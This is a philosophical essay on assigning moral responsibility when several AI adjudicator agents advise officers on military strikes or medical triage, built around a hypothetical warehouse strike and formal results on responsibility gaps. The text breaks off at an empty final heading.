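# Assigning moral responsibility when several AI agents judge military and other high-stakes decisions

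## What a panel of AI adjudicators is and what responsibility means

When a person acts on advice from an AI system and someone is wrongly harmed, it can be hard to say who deserves blame and who must answer for the decision. It is harder when several AI systems give advice, because more contributors are involved and none of them may have settled the outcome alone. Moral philosophers, military lawyers and theorists of collective decisions have all worked on parts of this problem. Most of the examples come from military targeting, because armed forces already use AI to find and rank targets and the law of armed conflict sets out what an attacker must establish before attacking.

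An adjudicator agent is an AI system that judges whether a proposed act is permissible and reports a verdict. A panel is several of these agents judging the same case. The deciding officer is the human who receives the panel's verdicts and has authority to order or refuse the act.

In a hypothetical case, analysts believe that an armed group stores ammunition in a warehouse at the edge of a town, and they propose an air strike. Three adjudicator agents review the proposal. Each must decide whether the warehouse is a military objective, meaning roughly that it contributes to the enemy's military action and that destroying it would bring a definite advantage. Each must also decide whether the expected civilian harm is within the legal limit, meaning that it is not excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. An agent approves the strike only if it judges that both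 conditions are met. Each agent is right in 80% of cases. Its mistakes are either false approvals, which let through impermissible strikes, or false refusals, which block permissible ones. An officer reads the three verdicts and decides whether to strike.

Besides those two questions, Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed*, an article on AI in the US Army's fire against enemy artillery, lists legal duties to take feasible precautions for civilians and to assess the available information in good faith. Enemy guns always count as a military objective, but they may have moved by the time a shell lands. Information about the warehouse may also be out of date, since its occupants may have emptied it after the last satellite pass.

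The question about civilian harm is harder, because it compares things that have no common unit. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) retells a US colonel's example from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters shoot from the roof of an apartment building that may have families inside, and the soldiers below can destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. The researchers think the legal principles offer little guidance there. So the 80% in the warehouse case is a stipulation, which assumes that every case has a correct answer to score an agent against. That assumption is usually reasonable for the first question but often doubtful for the one about civilian harm.

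### What the agents are

A large language model is a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce new text. On its own, it answers a prompt and stops. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes an agent as such a model joined to a memory of past steps and to tools such as databases, search and code execution. The model interprets the goal, plans a step, uses a tool, checks the result and repeats this cycle until it has met the goal. An adjudicator agent for the warehouse might fetch recent imagery, look up how many people live in the surrounding streets, estimate the reach of the blast, and then write a verdict with reasons. Calling this output a "verdict", or saying that the agent "judges", does not imply that the system understands what it approves.

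An orchestrating agent divides a task among other agents or programs, gives each the information it needs, and combines their results. In one of Davidovic's illustrations, a radar measures a vehicle's speed as 45 mph and a camera tracker measures it as 38. A component further down uses the orchestrating model's description of the situation to treat the two readings as one vehicle, seen with different delays and from different angles. This is useful, but it also means that every component below the orchestrator takes its interpretation as given. In the warehouse case, an orchestrating agent could well write the file that all three adjudicators read. If that file describes a watchman's relatives as guards, three separate reviews start from the same mistake.

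### How close practice is

The US defence department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, wants to use AI agents in military decisions. Its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 set up seven "pace-setting projects" (Department of War, 2026). One of them, Agent Network, covers agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage. The department's overriding demand is speed. It wants the latest commercial models in its forces' hands within 30 days of public release, and it instructs readers of the strategy to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the fit between what a model does and what people intend it to do.

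Four days later the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an orchestrator, which is software that turns a commander's spoken or typed intent into instructions for fleets of uncrewed vehicles (DIU, 2026). It assigns tasks to vehicles and does not rule on strikes. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the bodies behind the challenge, called the human "the ethical decision maker".

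Agent Network launched on 25 June 2026, with predictive targeting among its first uses, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Department of War's official announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". It rules out autonomous selection or striking of targets, and it does not mention agents that assess whether a strike is permissible. It is also not obvious that anyone could monitor such agents once units start building their own. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence-security official from outside the programme was enthusiastic about the technology but expected that tracking every agent's performance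 would be a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

Other parts of the panel exist too. The Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that US forces used in the 2026 war on Iran, has more than 100,000 users (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Press accounts of that war describe software from Maven's maker, Palantir, that reasons automatically about the legal grounds for a strike. Al Jazeera's *Can AI systems make moral decisions in war?*, citing The Intercept, reports that the Pentagon has cut its civilian protection centre from 40 staff to nine while using AI tools to speed up assessments of civilian harm. Researchers also test language models on much the same questions as those about the warehouse. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures how far models keep to the legal rules of targeting and how much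 civilian harm they tolerate. Searches of public sources up to December 2026 found no armed force that runs a panel of AI agents to judge whether strikes are permissible. Davidovic thinks that agents make human judgement ineffectual in the steps they take over, but also finds it unclear how far their use on the battlefield has gone.

Medical triage and disaster response have the same structure. In triage, for example, a medic with one operating table and several wounded soldiers acts on rankings from a few agents, and a patient who had to wait dies. DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's research agency, grouped combat, triage and disaster relief together when it announced a programme called In the Moment, saying that all three demand fast decisions for which there is often no single right answer. Because two experienced leaders may choose differently in the same situation, the programme takes trusted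 people as its standard. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the goal as algorithmic decision-makers for battlefield triage that share the key decision-making attributes of trusted humans. In October 2025 the British defence laboratory Dstl used the programme's tools in trials with military medics to explore whether people delegate more readily to someone or something with priorities like their own. If they do, this preference carries a risk, because an officer who picked a panel for its similar priorities would get little correction from it.

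Triage differs from targeting in that the medic cannot postpone the choice. An officer who refuses the strike leaves the warehouse standing and can reconsider the next day, but a medic who rejects every ranking still chooses who waits by treating one patient first.

### Senses of responsibility

Suppose two agents approve the strike on the warehouse and one refuses. The officer orders the strike, and the building turns out to have sheltered displaced families. People will ask who was responsible, but they will not all mean the same thing by "responsible".

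Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one deserves blame for it. The pilot and the analyst who proposed the target both have it, and the two approving agents have it if their verdicts influenced the officer's decision. Moral responsibility means being an appropriate subject of praise or blame. A pilot who had every reason to trust the order may have little or none.

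Some responsibility comes with a post. The officer is responsible for strikes in that sector before any of them happens, much as a captain is responsible for a ship even while the captain is asleep. The law relies heavily on this kind of responsibility. CNN reported that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI.

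Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences, even if nobody did anything wrong. Each of the Department of War's pace-setting projects has a "single accountable leader" and must show its progress to the deputy secretary every month. This makes the leader accountable for the project's pace but does not establish who is accountable for a strike. Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation under some rule of law. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defect that no reasonable care would have caught, even though it is not to blame. Someone can also be to blame for a careless act that breaks no law.

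Public arguments about responsibility often shift between these senses. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, according to CNN, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." His statement concerns roles and perhaps causes, but it doesn't settle moral responsibility, which depends on what the humans could do and what they knew.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had control over whether it came about and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. An officer who never asked how old a satellite image was cannot plead ignorance of its age, because they should have known it.

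Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, formalise both conditions. They say a person had control if, at some point in the decision process, that person had a strategy to prevent the outcome whatever anyone else did. Their example is the procedure for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. Only the President can authorise a launch. Two officers must then turn their keys simultaneously, and the keys are 12 feet apart so that nobody can turn both. If the missiles are launched, all three people had control, because the President could have withheld the order and either officer could have refused to turn their key.

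Suppose the country is under nuclear attack, the President gives the order to launch, and one officer does not turn the key. Under this definition, nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch. The President could not, since the officers might refuse, and neither officer could, since the other might refuse. That is an odd conclusion about the officer who did not turn the key. Naumov and Tao say they define only one kind of responsibility, and they note that a President who withholds the order is responsible in another sense, that of seeing to it that no strike takes place. Still, the example is a reason for caution about formal results in this field, because they depend on how much power a person must have had before the definition counts it as control.

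The definition comes from the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he or she could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated this principle in 1969 in order to attack it. A man might shoot someone for his own reasons, unaware that a third party would have made him shoot if he had wavered. He could not have avoided the killing, yet he seems blameworthy. Philosophers still argue about such cases. If Frankfurt was right, an officer who willingly orders a strike is not excused just because headquarters would have forced it through anyway.

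Naumov and Tao illustrate the role of knowledge with the drawing of straws. Alice holds a long straw and a short one with the ends hidden, and Bob picks one. Picking the other straw would have changed the result, so in a thin sense Bob could have prevented it, but he had no way of telling which straw to pick, and it would be silly to blame him. A person is therefore responsible only if they had a strategy to prevent the outcome and knew what it was.

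The officer in the warehouse case easily passes this test, since anyone with authority to refuse a strike knows how to stop one. But the officer may not know what they would be authorizing. Knowing how to refuse is not much help, because refusing every strike would prevent the lawful ones along with the unlawful ones. From three approvals, the officer can learn that the agents found no bar to the strike, but very little about whether they examined the right building. A person who relies on a panel is more likely to fail the ordinary moral condition of knowing what one is doing than the formal condition of knowing how to bring about a result.

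### Many hands and two kinds of gap

Even without AI, many people make the decisions that lead to a military strike. van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, starting with the political decision to go to war, and they conclude that "there is no single moral decision maker". People at each stage decide with the information available at their level and at that moment. van Diggelen and colleagues also count delegating a decision and holding back as moral decisions. This leads to the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult, sometimes impossible, to attribute moral responsibility to any one of them.

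AI adds people to the list of those involved in a decision. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) includes the people who designed a system and those who labelled its training data, and argues that the capacity to decide and act is now distributed between humans and machines and arises from their interaction. This is a persuasive account of what causes targeting decisions, but it does not settle whether anyone on the longer list deserves blame.

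The problem of many hands can also take different forms. Sometimes a particular person is to blame but nobody can find out who, and better records would help. Sometimes several people are responsible and each can point to the others. This is diffusion of responsibility, and the missile example invites it because each of three people could have stopped the launch. Sometimes no one is properly responsible, which is a responsibility gap that better records cannot fill.

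Naumov and Tao note that writers use "responsibility gap" in two senses. In the first, the decider is not the kind of thing that can bear responsibility. The standard examples are small children and animals, and many philosophers add AI systems. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist whom Al Jazeera interviewed, categorically denies that AI systems can bear responsibility and thinks that people who treat them as moral decision-makers are abdicating a human task. In the second sense, the deciders may be capable of bearing responsibility, but the procedure divides the decision so that none of them is individually responsible for the result.

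Variations on the warehouse case show that the two gaps are separate. If the officer is removed and a majority of the three agents can release the weapon, both gaps may be present. If three colonels replace the agents and vote at the same moment by secret ballot, the deciders are plainly capable of bearing blame, but none of them could have guaranteed either result alone. Naumov and Tao reach the same verdict about a committee of three academics who decide by majority. If one AI agent replaces the colonels, the decision is no longer divided, but the doubt about whether a machine can be blamed remains. The gaps also need separate remedies, because proving that machines are moral agents would not give any voter control over the outcome, and redesigning the vote would not make a machine capable of bearing blame.

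Putting the officer back, with real authority to order or refuse, closes the responsibility gap created by dividing the decision, at least under Naumov and Tao's definition of control. It also means that a human, who can bear blame, makes the decision, though that person may not know enough to deserve the blame.

These gaps may also affect how people behave before anything has gone wrong. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that pessimists about military decision aids worry that the more easily personnel can blame the technology when things go wrong, the less care they will take to prevent it. If they are right, the belief that blame will fall elsewhere is enough to make soldiers careless, even if philosophers eventually show that the gap was an illusion.

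## Deciding who can bear responsibility: machines, people or institutions

An inquiry into the warehouse strike has to decide which parties can deserve blame before it decides how much each deserves. Suppose it assigns half the blame to the officer and a sixth to each of the three agents. If software cannot be a fitting target of blame, the inquiry has assigned half the blame for the deaths to things that cannot bear it, and the officer looks less guilty only because three programs were given a share.

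The obvious alternative to blaming the machines is to blame the people who build and use them, or the armed forces and companies those people work for. But two well-known arguments, one about machines that learn and one about weapons that choose their own targets, conclude that sometimes nobody is responsible.

### Machines that learn

The term "responsibility gap" goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines break the usual rule for assigning blame. Under that rule, the operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for a defective one. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The operating manual, even an unwritten one, tells the operator what to expect and so gives the operator control. Matthias's argument runs roughly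 as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has information that the supervisor lacks.
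4. Society will not give such machines up.

The first three premises imply that nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines do, and the fourth implies that the harm will continue. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the system has changed its own settings since installation. Because the system learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable.

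The claim about prediction is the weakest part of this argument. A manufacturer may know how often its lifts go wrong without knowing when, and Matthias dismisses this knowledge because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. That seems too strict. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in five is responsible for deciding to operate, even though nobody could have said which patient would die. The officer in the warehouse case likewise knows that each agent is wrong in one case in five. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without advertising its dangers.

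The premise about learning also fits adjudicator agents rather badly, because developers usually fix a language model's internal settings before release. An agent's memory of earlier cases can still change what it does, however. The problem of opacity does apply to these agents, because nobody can simply read what a neural network has learned. Testers have to feed it examples and watch how it responds.

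Matthias considers having a human expert verify each machine's output, but rejects this because people build these machines for situations where no expert is available. In the warehouse case, the officer nominally has that role. This kind of gap does not arise if the officer can check the agents' work. But if the verdicts arrive too fast, or depend on data the officer never sees, Matthias's argument applies even though the officer has the authority to refuse.

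### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are surrendering. A human who did this would face a war crimes trial, and Sparrow wants to know who should face one here. His argument can be set out like this:

1. Using a weapon in war is permissible only if someone can justly answer for the wrongful deaths it causes.
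2. The designers cannot, because they built the weapon to make its own choices.
3. The commander cannot, because the order to deploy the weapon did not determine whom it would attack.
4. The weapon cannot, because nobody can punish it in the way that responsibility requires.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, however accurate they are.

The premise about punishment has drawn an obvious reply. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, points out that a company has no experiences either, yet people punish companies and boycott them. I doubt this settles the matter, to put it as a critic of Courtenage might: a fine on a company hurts managers and shareholders, who can then change how it behaves, while a penalty on a machine hurts nobody inside it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*

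, a handbook chapter from 2025, makes a related point: there is no sense in blaming something that the blame cannot affect.

The premise about the commander is more doubtful. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that war is a collective act. Because soldiers do not fight strictly for their own ends, he argues, no soldier has ever acted autonomously in Sparrow's sense, and soldiers always share responsibility with the commanders who direct them. He gives the example of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others from his unit, raped a fourteen-year-old girl and murdered her and her family. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. He and the leaders who kept him on duty were each fully to blame. The case supports Schieman's view when a commander has had warning signs, but supports it less when a machine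 fails without warning.

Sparrow's premises are also hard to reconcile. The weapon must be independent enough to clear the commander and the designers of blame, but not so much like a person that it can be blamed itself. Sparrow thinks a weapon can meet both conditions, and compares such weapons to child soldiers. The handbook chapter uses the same comparison against him, and its reading seems better. If an officer arms a child who then kills civilians, most people would blame the officer, who knew that something like this could happen and that no one could prevent it once the child was armed.

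Schieman reports that Sparrow sees no new ethical problem in self-guided weapons as long as a human selects the targets. Sparrow's argument therefore does not apply to a panel that only advises an officer who really decides, but it does apply if the officer merely passes on the panel's approvals.

### Could a machine bear the blame?

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that whether something counts as an agent depends on the level of description. An adjudicator agent is arithmetic when described by its code, but when described by its behaviour, it responds to its surroundings, changes its state without outside prompting and can adapt its own rules. Floridi and Sanders think that a system with these capacities can be a source of morally good or bad actions. But they separate this from responsibility, as Courtenage notes, because machines lack the psychological component that blame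 requires. Their view lets engineers correct or withdraw an agent that keeps approving bad strikes without first settling whether it has a mind, but it doesn't identify anyone an inquiry could blame.

Christian List went further in 2021 by comparing AI systems with companies and other group agents. Courtenage sets out the comparison using three conditions for responsibility: controlling one's actions, intending them, and knowing what harm they will do. A company has procedures for choosing between options, plans that record its goals, and policies that define harm. A machine can have a functional equivalent of each. If these features are enough to make a company responsible, it is hard to see why their equivalents would not make a machine responsible. List tentatively concluded that some AI systems might qualify as responsible agents. He also suggested that regulators should allow autonomous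 systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or someone else has taken on the liability.

Courtenage accepts most of the comparison between machines and companies but thinks it fails on control. Suppose someone secretly manipulates a man's mind so that he cannot conceive of doing anything but harm his neighbour. He acts on his own desires, but he is not to blame, because another person put them there. Courtenage argues that design does the same to a machine, since it fixes what the machine will want and how it will choose. Companies are designed too, but they consist of people whose wills the design does not control. A board can rewrite the company's goals because its members have come to care about something else. A machine has users and developers, but they are not parts of it. Even a machine that rewrote its own code would not escape its design, because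 it would judge every change by standards that came from the original design.

But upbringing also shapes what people want, and nobody excuses all adults for that reason. Courtenage accepts that a machine with a sufficiently general design might be free enough to be responsible, but does not say how general the design must be. This omission matters for language models, because their developers train them on vast amounts of human writing and do not specify each goal by hand. The argument gives a reason to doubt that today's machines are responsible, but it does not show that no machine could be.

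Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, sets a different test. A moral agent must be able to deliberate, reflect on its reasons and act on the result. It need not be conscious, so states and companies can pass. A machine would need what Erskine calls reflexive autonomy, the ability to evaluate and revise the code that guides it for reasons of its own. The Phalanx, a naval gun system that can find and engage targets by itself, lacks this ability. Erskine finds no machine that has it and leaves open whether one ever could. If Courtenage is right about self-rewriting machines, the test would be much harder to pass, because a machine's reasons might never be its own.

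Sarma (2026) makes a more sweeping claim in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, that language models trained by a common method cannot treat any act as simply forbidden. In this method, people rank a model's answers, and developers then reward the model for answers that would rank highly. This combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score, so Sarma infers that the model can trade any value against any other. But a training process that maximises a score need not produce a system that reasons by maximising it. Evolution favoured reproduction, yet people still keep promises that leave them with fewer children. Sarma's argument is a good reason not to take a model's word that it has absolute limits, but it is not the proof that Sarma intends it to be.

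### A panel as a group agent

Companies can be responsible for decisions that no single employee made. Could a panel of AI agents also be responsible, even if none of them is a moral agent?

A panel of AI agents can at least reach a position that none of its members holds. Suppose three agents vote separately on whether a warehouse is a military objective, whether the expected civilian harm is within the limit, and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. If each agent answers no to a different question, all three oppose the strike. But each question gets two yes votes, so the panel approves it.

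Erskine also requires an institution to have an identity beyond that of its members, a way to commit to a policy and reflect on its reasons, the means to carry out its decisions, continuity over time, and a conception of itself as a unit. A panel of three agents that receive a file, vote and stop has very little of this. Engineers could add some of it, for instance by giving the panel a permanent record of past verdicts and a procedure for reviewing its mistakes and changing its own rules. List's approach looks at how a system functions, so such a panel might eventually qualify even if no agent in it did.

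Courtenage would deny that a panel of AI agents can bear responsibility, because adding more designed parts does not create a will independent of the design. In a company, people supply that will. The more plausible group agent is therefore the whole targeting unit, including the officer, the analysts and the commanders who can change its procedures. The panel would be part of how the unit decides, like a committee's voting rules, and blame would go to the unit and its people.

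### People who share responsibility or accept it in advance

In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) denies that unpredictable weapons create a gap in moral responsibility, though there may be a gap in legal responsibility. Politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, to be unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators share that responsibility if they knew the weapon was unpredictable.

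Miller's model case is a drone strike on a man whom a soldier has seen digging in the ground, apparently to plant a bomb. Analysts study close-up video and confirm the suspicion, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each does a different job, but they kill the man together, so they are jointly responsible for his death and individually responsible for their own parts in it. An analyst cannot leave the responsibility to the commander, because the analyst's job is to give an independent judgement.

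This works well for people who know they are acting together and what they are doing. It is less convincing for an engineer at a commercial AI company whose general-purpose model ends up on a targeting panel. The engineer may be to blame for hiding a known defect, but did not join in attacking a warehouse the way the analyst did. Miller also expects that training can stop analysts from relying too heavily on AI, which is a rather optimistic empirical assumption.

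Erskine argues that the institution itself can also bear responsibility. States wage war, and blaming only individuals can leave out part of the wrong. If a ministry bought an unreliable panel under a policy that many officials shaped over several years, the ministry may be to blame even when no single official is. Matthias has moved in a similar direction, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

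Someone can also close the gap by accepting responsibility beforehand. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees to answer for whatever the machines do. A stricter version applies to everyone who designs, develops or uses the weapon. They must know that it may behave in ways nobody can foresee, and each must voluntarily accept the blame as an individual. Even then, this version permits taking that risk only with weapons that are not meant to kill or permanently injure anyone.

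However, a person can accept blame without deserving it. A mother who pays for a window her son broke has taken on a duty to put things right. A general who signs for the panel likewise takes on a duty to explain its failures and compensate its victims. Whether the general also deserves blame depends on what they knew about the panel and what they could have done about it. The requirement that acceptance be voluntary may also not be met at lower ranks, since an officer ordered to use the panel has not really chosen to take the risk.

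### Would a gap matter?

Some philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is exaggerated. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no gap, because practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to accommodate new technology. In 2022, Peter Königs asked when such gaps are supposed to occur and why they would matter.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* develops both lines of thought. Its main example is a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk of a seizure, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist while having one. The driver had no control at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because they knowingly took the risk. The same goes for a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knowing that it might kill civilians. This is a strong reply to Matthias and Sparrow, but the chapter acknowledges that there may still be a responsibility gap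 if nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred.

The chapter then argues that even a real gap need not be a moral disaster, because other things can serve the purposes of blame. One purpose is to prevent the harm from happening again, and a programmer may be able to do that by repairing the system. That works for a faulty program, but the people who chose to rely on it may be less careful next time if nothing happens to them. Another purpose is to affirm the worth of the victim, which the chapter says a funeral can also do. This argument is weaker still, because a funeral honours someone who died, whether in an accident or a crime, but does not acknowledge that anyone wronged them. The families from the warehouse could reasonably want that acknowledgement as well as a funeral.

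### Whom people blame

People do blame machines, whatever philosophers conclude. Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz tested this in 2019 with a case similar to the warehouse strike. In three surveys, participants read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent that had to decide whether to fire a missile at a terrorist compound. Firing would endanger a child, but cancelling the strike would risk a terrorist attack. About 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and 51% about the drone. More than 80% of those who were comfortable thought the agent should fire, whether it was human or artificial. But they blamed humans and machines differently, apparently because they were less inclined to see a machine as part of a chain of command that could justify its decision.

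Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha ran two experiments on bail decisions in 2021, with 200 participants each. Participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree for the same task, and expected both to justify their decisions, even when the AI or human only gave advice. They assigned more forward-looking responsibility to the humans. Lima and other colleagues ran two more studies in 2021, with 3,559 participants in total. They found that people wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not think the punishment would achieve deterrence or retribution.

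Blame can also shift towards the human. Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people in 2020 about fatal crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. Participants put more blame on whichever one made a mistake, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. If people judge the warehouse strike in the same way, an officer who carelessly accepts a false approval will draw attention away from the panel's defects and the people who bought the panel.

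All of these experiments used imagined cases with a single machine, so they show little about how blame spreads over three machines, and they don't show who deserves it. They do suggest that an inquiry could blame software without seeming absurd to the public, which makes that mistake easier to make. Erskine thinks that people who use such systems are also prone to it, and may come to see themselves as following a machine's instructions when the decision is still theirs.

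### Who answers for the warehouse

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the strike that killed displaced families after a two-to-one vote, the third agent refused because it had noted washing lines in the yard. The positions lead to different answers about who is responsible.

| Position | Who can bear moral responsibility for the deaths |
|---|---|
| Matthias | The officer, if able to check the verdicts; otherwise possibly nobody, and society bears the cost |
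| Sparrow | The officer, if the decision was really the officer's; if not, the unit should not have used the panel |
| Floridi and Sanders | Humans only, though the agents are sources of wrong actions and need correction |
| List | Possibly the panel, if it functions as a moral agent; otherwise someone else should have taken on liability beforehand |
| Courtenage | People and the organisations they make up, but not the agents or the panel |
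| Erskine | The officer and other individuals, and the state as an institution |
| Miller | The officer, analysts and commanders jointly, with a share for designers who knew the risks |
| Champagne and Tonkens | A senior person who agreed in advance to answer for the machines |
| *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* | The officer, who knowingly took the risk, provided this kind of harm was foreseeable |

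The case for assigning any moral responsibility to agents like these three is weak. They helped cause the strike, and their errors matter to anyone trying to prevent another, but the inquiry should not assign each of them a sixth of the blame or automatically transfer those shares to the officer. The officer is to blame for ignoring the washing lines if there was time to look into them. If headquarters allowed ninety seconds per target and never passed on the third agent's reasons, much of the blame belongs to the people who set up the procedure and the institution that kept it.

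## Dividing the authority to decide

Someone has to settle how much the panel's verdicts count. A commander might let a majority of the agents decide, give each agent a veto, or leave the officer free to ignore all three agents. The agents could return the same verdicts and the warehouse could burn under any of these rules, but the rule would affect who could have prevented it.

Naumov and Tao base their account of control on what they call counterfactual responsibility. An agent, whether a person or a machine, is responsible for an outcome in this sense if, at some point in the procedure, it had a strategy that guaranteed the other outcome whatever everyone else did. This kind of responsibility depends only on power, so a program can have it without being a fitting target of blame.

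### Working back from the end

To find out who had such a strategy, one starts with the ways the procedure can end and works backwards. For a given agent and a given outcome, say a refusal, Naumov and Tao build up the set of points from which the agent can guarantee that outcome:

1. Every end point where the outcome is a refusal belongs to the set.
2. An earlier point belongs to the set if the agent has a move there that leads to a point already in the set, whatever the others do at the same moment.

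If the strike goes ahead, the agent is responsible for it when at least one point along the way was in this set.

Under this method, as described earlier, the President and both officers are responsible for an American missile launch, but nobody is responsible for the lack of one. Each of them can block a launch but cannot cause one alone. This arrangement may suit nuclear weapons if an unauthorised launch is the greatest danger.

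### A point where one party can go either way

In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean facing an unpopular decision can say yes, say no, or hand the question to a committee of three that votes by paper ballot. If the committee decides, none of its members is responsible. The dean is responsible whichever way the vote goes, because the dean could have given either answer at the start. The same is true of a commander who could have ruled on the warehouse but sent the file to three agents instead.

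An agent is a "dictator" at a point in a decision procedure if it can guarantee either outcome from there. A procedure is an "elected dictatorship" if every path through it includes a point where some agent is a dictator. The dictator is "elected" in the sense that earlier moves determine who gets the power, and different paths can give it to different agents. In a simplified US Senate with only two senators, the Vice President becomes a dictator when the two disagree. When they agree, nobody is ever a dictator, and nobody is responsible for the result.

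Naumov and Tao prove that if everyone knows the earlier moves, a yes-or-no procedure has no responsibility gap exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. Half of this is easy, since a dictator could have guaranteed the opposite of whatever happened. The other half takes a longer argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a procedure has no gap, yet on some path nobody is ever a dictator. Somebody on that path must at some point have been able to guarantee something, or nobody would be responsible for how it ended.
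2. Take the earliest such point, and suppose that an agent there can guarantee a strike but not a refusal. Nobody else can guarantee a refusal there either, because this agent could defeat them.
3. Let the agent pursue its strike. As long as it does, no one else can gain the power to guarantee a refusal, and the others can move so that the agent never gains that power itself.
4. The strike goes ahead, and at no point could anyone have guaranteed a refusal. That is a gap, which contradicts the first step.

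The theorem covers only decisions with two possible outcomes. Naumov and Tao use an abstract example to show that it fails with three, and triage offers a concrete example. Suppose a medic removes one of three wounded soldiers from the list for the only operating table, and a surgeon then chooses between the other two. The medic could have prevented any of the three from getting the table, so somebody is always responsible. Yet at no point can either the medic or the surgeon guarantee the table to whichever of the three soldiers they choose. An officer who can order, refuse or postpone a strike also faces three outcomes.

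### Four rules for the warehouse

Suppose the three agents vote simultaneously, and two approvals are enough to release the weapon. Then no agent is counterfactually responsible for a strike or a refusal, because that would require a vote that could have prevented the outcome however the others voted, and no single vote can do that under majority rule. This is true even after a two-to-one vote to strike, when either approving agent could have changed the result by voting differently.

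If the weapon fires only when all three agents approve, any one of them can stop a strike, so all three are responsible when it goes ahead. No agent can guarantee a strike alone, so none is responsible when a strike is refused.

A third rule requires approval by a majority of the agents and then the officer's consent. Jiang and Naumov (2025) analyse a similar rule in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. Suppose the board votes no, the prisoner is executed, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent. The board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's life, because the governor might have refused, and the governor could not overrule the board, so nobody is responsible for the death. Letting the governor go first would only swap the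 two roles. In the warehouse case, the officer is responsible for a strike and for refusing one that the panel approved, but nobody is responsible when the panel blocks a strike.

Finally, the officer may read the verdicts and then do as they see fit. This makes the officer a dictator on every path.

| Rule | Who is responsible for a strike | Who is responsible for a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the agents binds | Nobody | Nobody |
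| All three agents must approve | All three agents | Nobody |
| Majority of the agents, then the officer's consent | The officer | The officer, if the agents approved; nobody, if they blocked the strike |
| Officer decides last and freely | The officer | The officer |

Whether the gap under the consent rule matters depends on the consequences of a refusal. If the panel wrongly blocks the strike, the armed group may use the ammunition to kill people the following week, and nobody will have been able to guarantee otherwise. But the theorem implies that closing the gap requires giving somebody the power to order a strike that the panel has found impermissible. People who want the panel to prevent unlawful strikes will dislike that power.

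A compromise would send cases the panel blocks to a more senior commander, who could decide either way. The officer would then be the dictator when the panel approves, and the senior commander when it refuses, so there would be no responsibility gap. Overruling the panel would also require someone of higher rank. But if the senior commander overruled it every week, the panel's review would become a formality.

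### Taking turns

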